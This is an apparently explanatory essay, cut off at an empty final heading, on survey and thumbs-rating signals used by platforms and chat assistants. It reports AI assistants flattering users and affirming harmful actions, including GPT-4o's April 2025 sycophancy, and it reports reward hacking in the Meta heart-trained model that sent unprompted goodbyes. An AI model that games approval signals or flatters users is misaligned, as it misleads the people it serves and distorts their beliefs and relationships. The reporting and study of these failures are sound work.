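When YouTube added watch time to its recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 percent. It kept the change because it thought watch time showed a video's value better than clicks did. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention later rose.

Watch time also had a weakness. Cristos Goodrow, who wrote the 2021 post, gives the example of nights when he stayed up watching random videos instead of learning a language. According to Fortune (2019), YouTube said it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly with surveys.

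YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also shows that the length of a test can affect its result. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5 percent three weeks after the change but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. YouTube's post mentions only a 0.5 percent gain over two and a half months.

YouTube doesn't treat satisfaction as the final standard either. According to the post, some viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but the company still doesn't want to recommend them.

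Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, disputes the company's account and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being. The post can't settle the dispute because it lists the signals YouTube uses but not their weights.

### Facebook's "worth your time" and "bad for the world"

Facebook has asked users whether a post was "worth your time" and used predictions of their answers to rank posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding these predictions to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The result shows that the survey can help with quality, but it doesn't measure whether users were more satisfied.

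Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that a team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and moved those posts down. In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said this led the team to try something else.

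The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman told the reporters that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. But the summary shows that the team replaced the first version because visits fell. If that version had had the same effect as the clickbait rules, visits might have recovered later.

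The survey asked whether posts were good or bad for the world, not whether people were satisfied with them, although this case is often taken as a conflict between satisfaction and engagement. Someone can enjoy an angry post about politicians and also think it is bad for the world, just as people in the self-driving car surveys could admire one car and want to buy another. Some users may have opened Facebook less because they saw fewer posts they enjoyed.

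Former Facebook employees have also said that the company chose the question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey's agreement with those measures is not independent evidence that users and the company share a view of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change.

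### Who answers, and when

People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. TikTok's researchers correct for this by predicting how likely each person is to answer and giving more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. If one viewer answers 10 percent of the surveys she sees and another answers 2 percent, each answer from the second counts five times as much. This works only if the people who answer resemble the non-respondents they stand in for. A viewer too annoyed with the app to answer may have no close match among those who do. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may answer at random.

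The wording affects the answers too. Workshop participants had often gotten different results from "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A question about the world may invite answers that make the respondent look good. Participants also had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good videos from excellent ones. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Arab News reports that YouTube used survey data to promote videos that people would rank among the best they had watched recently, a higher standard than being worth the time.

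Timing may be the most serious limitation. Kuaishou's questionnaire can appear once someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so people don't have to rely on memory. But they also answer before they know how they will feel about the evening as a whole. In this respect, the survey is closer to a thumbs rating than to hindsight feedback. The woman who stays up late might be satisfied with each of 40 clips and still regret watching so many, and a survey about single videos would record only her satisfaction.

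Some platforms ask about a longer period than a single video. Meta has asked people about their experiences over the previous seven days, though the answers depend on what they remember. Other platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins. That gives people some hindsight, but it misses anyone who disliked the last session so much that they never came back.

Survey questions about the whole platform could show whether gains on individual items add up to a better experience. However, most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for platforms to detect reliably. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users whose feed had been redesigned around "meaningful social interaction" and users who had gone six months without the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such null results don't show that platforms have no effect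 on well-being.

### Survey models that use engagement data

A model that predicts survey answers may rely heavily on the engagement data that the survey is supposed to correct. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta trains a small model on the answers, using the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs. It then gives videos with high predicted interest a "modest boost" in the ranking and demotes those with low predicted interest.

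If the model had only engagement predictions, it would give the gossip clip and the cooking lesson the same satisfaction score whenever their expected clicks, likes and viewing times were the same. It could still learn, for instance, that people who watch to the end without pressing "like" tend to be less satisfied. Meta's model also uses information about the content, so it doesn't simply repeat the engagement score. But it probably works least well for videos that people watch eagerly and regret for reasons that neither their behavior nor the content data show.

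A company can introduce the same bias when it checks whether its survey is valid. Li and colleagues found that users engaged more than average with videos they called satisfying and less with those they called unsatisfying, and took this as evidence that the questionnaire was valid. Some agreement is reassuring because it suggests the answers aren't random. But a survey would fail this check if users' answers often contradicted their engagement, even if those answers were accurate.

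### Company results in 2025 and 2026

Platforms now describe surveys as a normal part of ranking. A YouTube help page lists maximizing "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals. In a 2025 interview covered by Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Beaupré said the system uses satisfaction surveys alongside click rates and watch time.

Companies mostly report that satisfaction and engagement rose together in their recent experiments. In Meta's tests of its interest survey, with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. In Kuaishou's seven-day test, satisfied answers rose by 0.5 to 0.9 percent, watch time by about 0.5 percent, and seven-day retention by about 0.04 percent.

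These results show that a platform can raise its survey scores without reducing use. They can't show how often raising scores does reduce use, because companies have little reason to publish tests of changes they rejected. The public knows about Facebook's first "bad for the world" test only because reporters saw an internal document.

Companies may also come to prefer questions that predict visits over questions that measure benefit. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well three surveys on a large social media platform, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers, helped predict whether a user would return the next day. Without any survey, the model was right 78 percent of the time. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests did not significantly improve accuracy. Adding answers about how likely they were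 to return for more posts like it raised accuracy to 83 percent.

The researchers, who work at Meta, then adjusted the platform's ranking using predicted answers to the question about returning. Over 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03 percent, with a margin of error nearly as large, and reports of bad content fell by 1.4 percent. They acknowledge that these results don't establish any long-term value to users.

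People return to a platform for reasons other than satisfaction, and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) mentions habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives. Someone who wishes she opened an app less could truthfully answer "very likely" whenever a survey in the app asked whether she would return.

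## Thumbs-up ratings in deployed chat assistants

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each reply. The buttons work as a satisfaction survey that doesn't interrupt users, and each rating applies to a particular reply. Companies have also trained models directly on these ratings. OpenAI did so for an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people.

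### From a tap to a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explain how a team at Meta turned one-tap ratings into a reward. They used the heart emoji, which people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot by pressing and holding it. The team put together a million replies, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and labeled a reply 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. They then trained a reward model to predict the probability $p$ of a heart by minimizing the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, where $y$ is the label:

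$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)\,\big]$$

If the model predicts a 20 percent chance that the user will leave a heart on a reply, the loss is 1.61 when she does and 0.22 when she doesn't.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry rule, which needs two replies to the same prompt, this method needs only one. But it counts silence as a negative answer, so someone who was grateful for a reply and closed the app produces the same label as someone who hated it. Hearts are also rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the team raised their share to 10 percent of the training examples. This makes the predicted probabilities much too high, but in principle it doesn't change how the model ranks replies.

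The team then trained a language model to write replies that scored well. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the team updated the model using the best-scoring reply. Two other reward models, trained on comparisons by annotators, scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Han and colleagues kept those weights fixed, varied the weight on hearts, and gave each version to a random group of users for at least a million prompts.

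| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The model had learned that people leave hearts on cheerful replies and often on the last message of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts therefore started writing goodbyes to people who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

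Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking, which means raising a score without delivering what the score is meant to measure. They summarize their results as a gain of up to 28 percent in hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with that gain lost 16 percent on helpfulness, and its safety scores fell too. The gain is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, whereas any loss of helpfulness also affects the many replies that nobody rates. The smaller gain, of 9.7 percent, is less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though a single user may leave many hearts.

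### Who leaves a rating

Neither the users who rate replies nor the replies they rate are a random sample. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Suppose an assistant gives a flattering reply to 100,000 people and a candid one to another 100,000. The flattering reply satisfies 60 percent of its readers, and the candid one satisfies 80 percent. If satisfied readers leave a heart 0.3 percent of the time after flattery and 0.1 percent of the time after candor, the flattering reply gets 180 hearts and the candid one gets 80. The reward model would predict a heart for flattery more than twice as often, even though fewer people were satisfied with it. More data of the same kind would reinforce this prediction.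 TikTok's method of giving extra weight to people who rarely answer surveys wouldn't solve this either, because the same person may be more likely to tap the heart after a compliment than after useful criticism.

Thumbs ratings record some dissatisfaction. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 563,612 rated Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8 percent had a thumbs-up. People may mostly rate conversations that went unusually well or badly, so we can't infer from this that four out of five users were happy.

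Over time, software development also made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, while the share on more personal topics grew. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic errors, people may have less reason to complain about them, so other conversations make up more of the sample. If so, a company that regularly retrained on its newest ratings would give more and more weight to conversations like the woman's quarrel with her sister, without anyone deciding to.

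### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

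OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

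Changes that look harmless individually can combine in this way. Suppose the main signal favors a candid reply over a flattering one by 3 points. A new thumbs signal shifts the balance 2 points toward flattery, and a change to memory shifts it by 1.5. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher. With both, the flattering reply leads by half a point. Removing either change would reverse this result, so the problem can't be attributed to just one of them.

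OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor more agreeable replies. It also says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so broadly. The incident therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, where randomly chosen groups get different versions. These users seemed to like it.

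OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was checking the update partly with the same kind of rating it had just trained on. An A/B test can catch a model that users dislike, but if that training had made the model more flattering, the extra thumbs-ups would count as an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They hadn't explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Their judgment was close to an aspirational evaluation, since they knew OpenAI's written principles for the model and weren't seeking comfort about a conflict of their own. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

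The testers were right in this case, but we can't tell how often such warnings are right. Testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that turned out fine, and nobody would have had a reason to write about those. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, which would have been easier to act on than a vague feeling.

The risk was already well known. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined models' tendency to give answers that users rate highly instead of accurate ones. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

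### Competing accounts of the cause

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the clear winner, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and employees opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. After the release failed, several teams examined how HH had been trained and concluded that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

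That explanation is simpler than the one OpenAI published, and other evidence suggests it is incomplete. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. The first included an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe", and the second included one to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. If the texts are genuine, some of the agreeable behavior may have come from an instruction rather than from training. OpenAI could change an instruction overnight, and its first repair was a change to the system prompt.

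The version that OpenAI restored dated from March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had been too sycophantic, so the changes made in April can't explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI may already have been training on users' reactions, since its first post describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches models. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to another kind of user feedback. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two replies and asked which they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on such signals reportedly didn't improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning.

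These side-by-side choices solve one problem with thumbs ratings, because the user sees an alternative reply. But she still chooses in the moment, when she may prefer the more flattering one.

To measure what each change contributed, OpenAI would need to train versions that differed in only one of them. Han and colleagues did this with the weight on hearts, so their experiment is better evidence that rewarding approval changes a model's behavior than the GPT-4o incident is. They found that the model became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and gave replies that were less helpful, but they didn't measure whether it agreed more often with people who were wrong.

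### Return visits as a goal for assistants

OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month since early 2023, when it hired a measurement company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees objected because the company had previously cared more about research demonstrations than about use. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. HH also did well by that measure, so checking return visits as well as thumbs ratings didn't reveal the problem.

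Han and colleagues used return visits to justify training on hearts. Meta AI users who gave hearts to a larger share of the replies they received on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-ups. The researchers adjusted for how much people had used the assistant on the first day but, as with the platforms' surveys, people who liked it from the start may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

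OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company can't assume that a user who returns every day is doing well.

It remains unclear why the people in the A/B test liked a version that drew so many complaints after its release. They may have enjoyed the first few compliments, while people who used it longer grew tired of them. That would fit OpenAI's remark that it had overlooked how use changes over time. Most users may also never have minded the flattery. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and objecting to flattery in public makes a person look discerning, which isn't a motive when giving a private thumbs-up.

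### Protests over a less agreeable model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. Many users protested. Some said the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

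These protests don't fit the idea that people want candor on reflection and flattery only in the moment. The users had known GPT-4o for months and were saying what kind of assistant they wanted, not rating a reply seconds after reading it. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in more than how often they agreed with people, so users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its flattery. OpenAI responded by promising to make GPT-5 warmer and adding four preset personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It said all four met its internal standard for avoiding sycophancy. If its tests are accurate, an assistant can be warm without being sycophantic.

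Choosing a preset personality is a judgment made in advance, so the preset could give the woman on Friday the candor she asked for on Monday. But presets help only the people who choose one, and if they are as rare as the people who adjust their social media feeds, the default still matters most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

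OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would test for sycophancy before releases, let some volunteers try new versions early, and block a release over problems with the model's behavior even if the A/B tests looked good. In its first post, it also promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't explain in either post how it would measure that satisfaction, or say that it would stop training on thumbs ratings. These 2025 commitments don't establish how OpenAI weights such ratings in 2026.

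### Which Claude conversations users approved of

Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Anthropic's data by testing whether people give more thumbs-ups to conversations that could lead them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. An assistant might agree that a user's neighbors are spying on her, call her boyfriend a narcissist, or write her breakup message word for word. The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript usually can't show whether the harm occurred.

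To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and rate each type of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. They first did this for 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe rating was for potential for false beliefs, which appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

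The researchers then turned to the separate set of 563,612 rated conversations. They compared the thumbs-up rate in the flagged conversations with the overall rate of 79.8 percent. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying that she had sent the message and regretted it.

| What the conversation could distort | Thumbs-ups where there was potential | Thumbs-ups where there were signs of harm |
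|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The middle column suggests that people approve of such conversations, but there are other explanations. The set contains no alternative replies, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asks whether she was right to shout at her sister may be grateful just to be heard, and might have given a candid reply a thumbs-up too. Users also rated whole conversations, which may contain one flattering passage among many useful ones.

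The timing of the ratings may account for some of the difference. The share of ratings that were thumbs-ups rose from 76 percent in October 2024 to 84 percent a year later, and conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common. The flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when people gave more thumbs-ups overall. The average from June to October 2025 was about 83 percent, so conversations from those months would average about 3 points above the overall rate even if they contained nothing harmful. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics, but comparing conversations from the same month would be a better check.

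The labels are also imprecise. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that standard is easy to meet on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human chose "severe".

### When hindsight lowers a rating

The last column of the table is the closest the study comes to comparing ratings from before and after people learned how things turned out. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude wrote or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some said the words hadn't sounded like them. Conversations with signs of harmful actions got far fewer thumbs-ups than average.

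The researchers often identified harmful actions and value judgments by the user's regret, so they were partly selecting unhappy users. Someone who sent the message and was pleased with the outcome, or who regretted it but never came back to say so, wouldn't appear in this group. The group therefore doesn't show that acting on Claude's advice usually makes people dislike it.

Users still gave high ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs. In another group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in things such as conspiracies or hidden surveillance. Some had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or canceled subscriptions because of these beliefs. Most still held the beliefs and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that people can lose touch with reality without noticing.

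Asking people to rate advice later, after they have seen its results, can correct their earlier ratings only if they have found out what went wrong. The woman will know by Sunday if her message to her sister made the quarrel worse. But if the assistant has convinced her that her sister is plotting against her, she may see each new quarrel as further proof, and she might rate the advice even more highly a month later.

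### What a trained preference model rewards

High ratings influence a future assistant only if the company's reward model learns the same preference. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which they call a preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used Claude models to write 3,600 conversations that invited a harmful reply, and kept the 360 that proved most likely to get one. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each.

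To see what the preference model would encourage, they drew varying numbers of these replies and kept the one it scored highest. The more replies they drew, the more the result depended on the model's scores. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher or lower than others, their share among the winners should have risen or fallen as the number drawn increased, but it changed little.

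So the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such replies. This is somewhat reassuring, because users' raw ratings would suggest a clear preference for them. It also means that training against this model wouldn't reliably remove them. A reward model trained only on thumbs ratings might behave differently. The conversations were also invented to be difficult, so they don't represent normal use.

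Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the Claude model that judged the replies was inconsistent, and some of its judgments are debatable. In one example, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to decide what she should do first. One reply tells her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but adds that she knows her situation best and asks what sounds doable. The judge classified the first reply as disempowering. The preference model scored that reply about 0.98 higher than the other, which would mean choosing it 73 percent of the time under the standard choice rule. Many people would also prefer the first reply, since it gives the user the decision she asked for. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

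### Users who valued the agreement

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people describe sycophancy in their own words. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They read a selection closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

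About 9.5 percent of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behavior, and about 10 percent expressed positive ones. These figures are rough, because a word list can't reliably detect sarcasm or identify what a compliment refers to. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are also self-selected, and the period includes the protests over GPT-5. Still, the figures suggest that approval of the agreeable style wasn't limited to a few people.

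About 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom instructions or prompts for making ChatGPT less agreeable. One user had told it to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors. A company could check whether people with such instructions still give more thumbs-ups to replies that agree with them. This would directly test whether the preferences a person states in advance conflict with the same person's ratings in the moment, which isn't possible with the GPT-4o incident or the Claude logs.

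Some people discovered only later that an assistant's agreement had harmed them. ChatGPT's praise convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user lost all motivation after realizing that the praise was indiscriminate. The user would probably have given the responses excellent ratings during the months of enthusiasm.

Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, said the agreement had helped them. Some said it helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, though they also found users who worried about becoming addicted to validation. The study can't confirm the benefits or the harms because it relies on what people chose to post.

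Some of what these users valued may not have been sycophancy. One, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it takes courage to ask for help instead of just telling them they are wonderful. Acknowledging someone's courage comforts them without endorsing a mistaken belief or a bad plan. A thumbs-up for that reply would look the same in the training data as a thumbs-up for a reply calling the user a genius.

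## Randomized experiments with people who use chat assistants

People gave the flagged Claude conversations more thumbs-ups than average, but the logs don't contain the other replies Claude might have written. Researchers can supply alternatives in an experiment by randomly assigning people to an agreeable assistant or a less agreeable one. The groups differ beforehand only by chance, so if they later differ in how they rate the assistant or plan to treat a sister, the assistant is probably the cause. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, after measuring how often existing models take the user's side.

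### How often models affirm what users did

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, from March through August 2025 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). The results therefore don't describe the assistants of late 2026.

| What the user wrote | People who affirmed it | Models that affirmed it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice (3,027) | 39% | About 87% |
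| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong (2,000) | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions (6,560) | No figure | 47% |

According to the paper's summary, models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The figure in the preprint was 50 percent. The 49 seems to be an average of percentage points, because the gap on general advice is 48 points and the other two rates are 51 and 47 percent. A 48-point gap on general advice would mean models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked only posts that readers had condemned.

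The rates for general advice and harmful actions also leave out replies that took no explicit stance. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice remained. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in various ways.

### One conversation about a conflict

In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas where readers had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

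The table shows how the agreeable version changed people's average answers, compared with the disapproving one.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
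| Would use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People therefore preferred the assistant that made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. Those who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About half apologized or admitted fault after the agreeable reply, compared with three-quarters after the disapproving one.

The real conflicts are harder to interpret. Nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The disapproving assistant also condemned whatever the person had done, so it wasn't candid in the ordinary sense, and someone who rated it poorly might still have liked a fair reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

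People may also mistake flattery for candor. Participants called the agreeable assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. If the woman who asked for candor on Monday gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up on Friday, she may have believed it was candid. In that case, her preference wouldn't have changed, and a developer who attributed her rating to impatience or anger would be wrong.

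Approval can also change without any change in a reply's influence. In one experiment, researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they were told a human wrote it, but what they were told did not significantly affect whether they felt in the right or wanted to make amends.

### Adding a neutral assistant

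*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used three assistants with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides.

In one test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral assistant did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that some of the effect they found may have come from their disapproving assistant making people more apologetic.

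The preference for agreement held up better. In another study, 500 people talked briefly with all three assistants, without labels, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was picked by 54.6 percent of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

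A separate group of 228 people had rated what kinds of support they wanted for a personal problem, either from an AI or from somebody close to them. They valued understanding and validation much less from an AI than from a person, yet the sycophantic assistant provides validation. The two results come from different people, and the 228 raters did not have to choose between assistants, so the results suggest but don't establish a conflict between aspirational evaluations and choices in the moment.

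Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, who either discussed personal problems with one of the three assistants every other day or had no assistant. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt more understood by the assistant and found it more helpful, but were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and did not differ significantly in intellectual humility or in how well they felt others understood them.

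Some people might choose the agreeable assistant even if they knew what it was doing. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral replies in eleven scenarios and discussed their reactions. They often missed flattery or regarded it as normal chatbot behavior. Most resisted manipulation when they saw it as deceptive, but a smaller group recognized it and still accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is.

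### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Smokers may crave cigarettes more as they enjoy them less. Psychologists call the enjoyment "liking" and the desire to continue "wanting". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk to an AI that tries to befriend them.

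They made five versions of the same model, from cold and formal to warm and personal, using a steering vector, which is an adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens one kind of behavior. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic. They assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks and had them talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half of the participants discussed emotional topics and half discussed politics.

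The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, whole month | +0.2, not significant |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Would seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The advantage in engagement shrank because people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on short-term preferences overestimates how much people will value a warm assistant later. The evidence for this is strong, because a developer who compared the versions after one conversation would have measured nearly three times the advantage that remained after a month.

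Their evidence on wanting is weaker. Sadness at the end of each week rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the assistant. The researchers paid people to complete each week, so coming back didn't show how much they wanted to talk. In the main behavioral test, at the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four percent did, with no significant difference between warm and cold versions on average. The moderately warm version had the highest rate, but the rate for the coldest one was also high.

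Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. In another 45 percent, wanting and liking both rose. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would want the AI more while liking it less. The classification depends partly on the trend in each person's four weekly ratings of sadness, so it probably mislabels many individuals.

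The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the emotional conversations harmed them, because in a separate study, 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once had about the same emotional health a month later as those who had discussed emotions all month.

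### Following advice and benefiting from it

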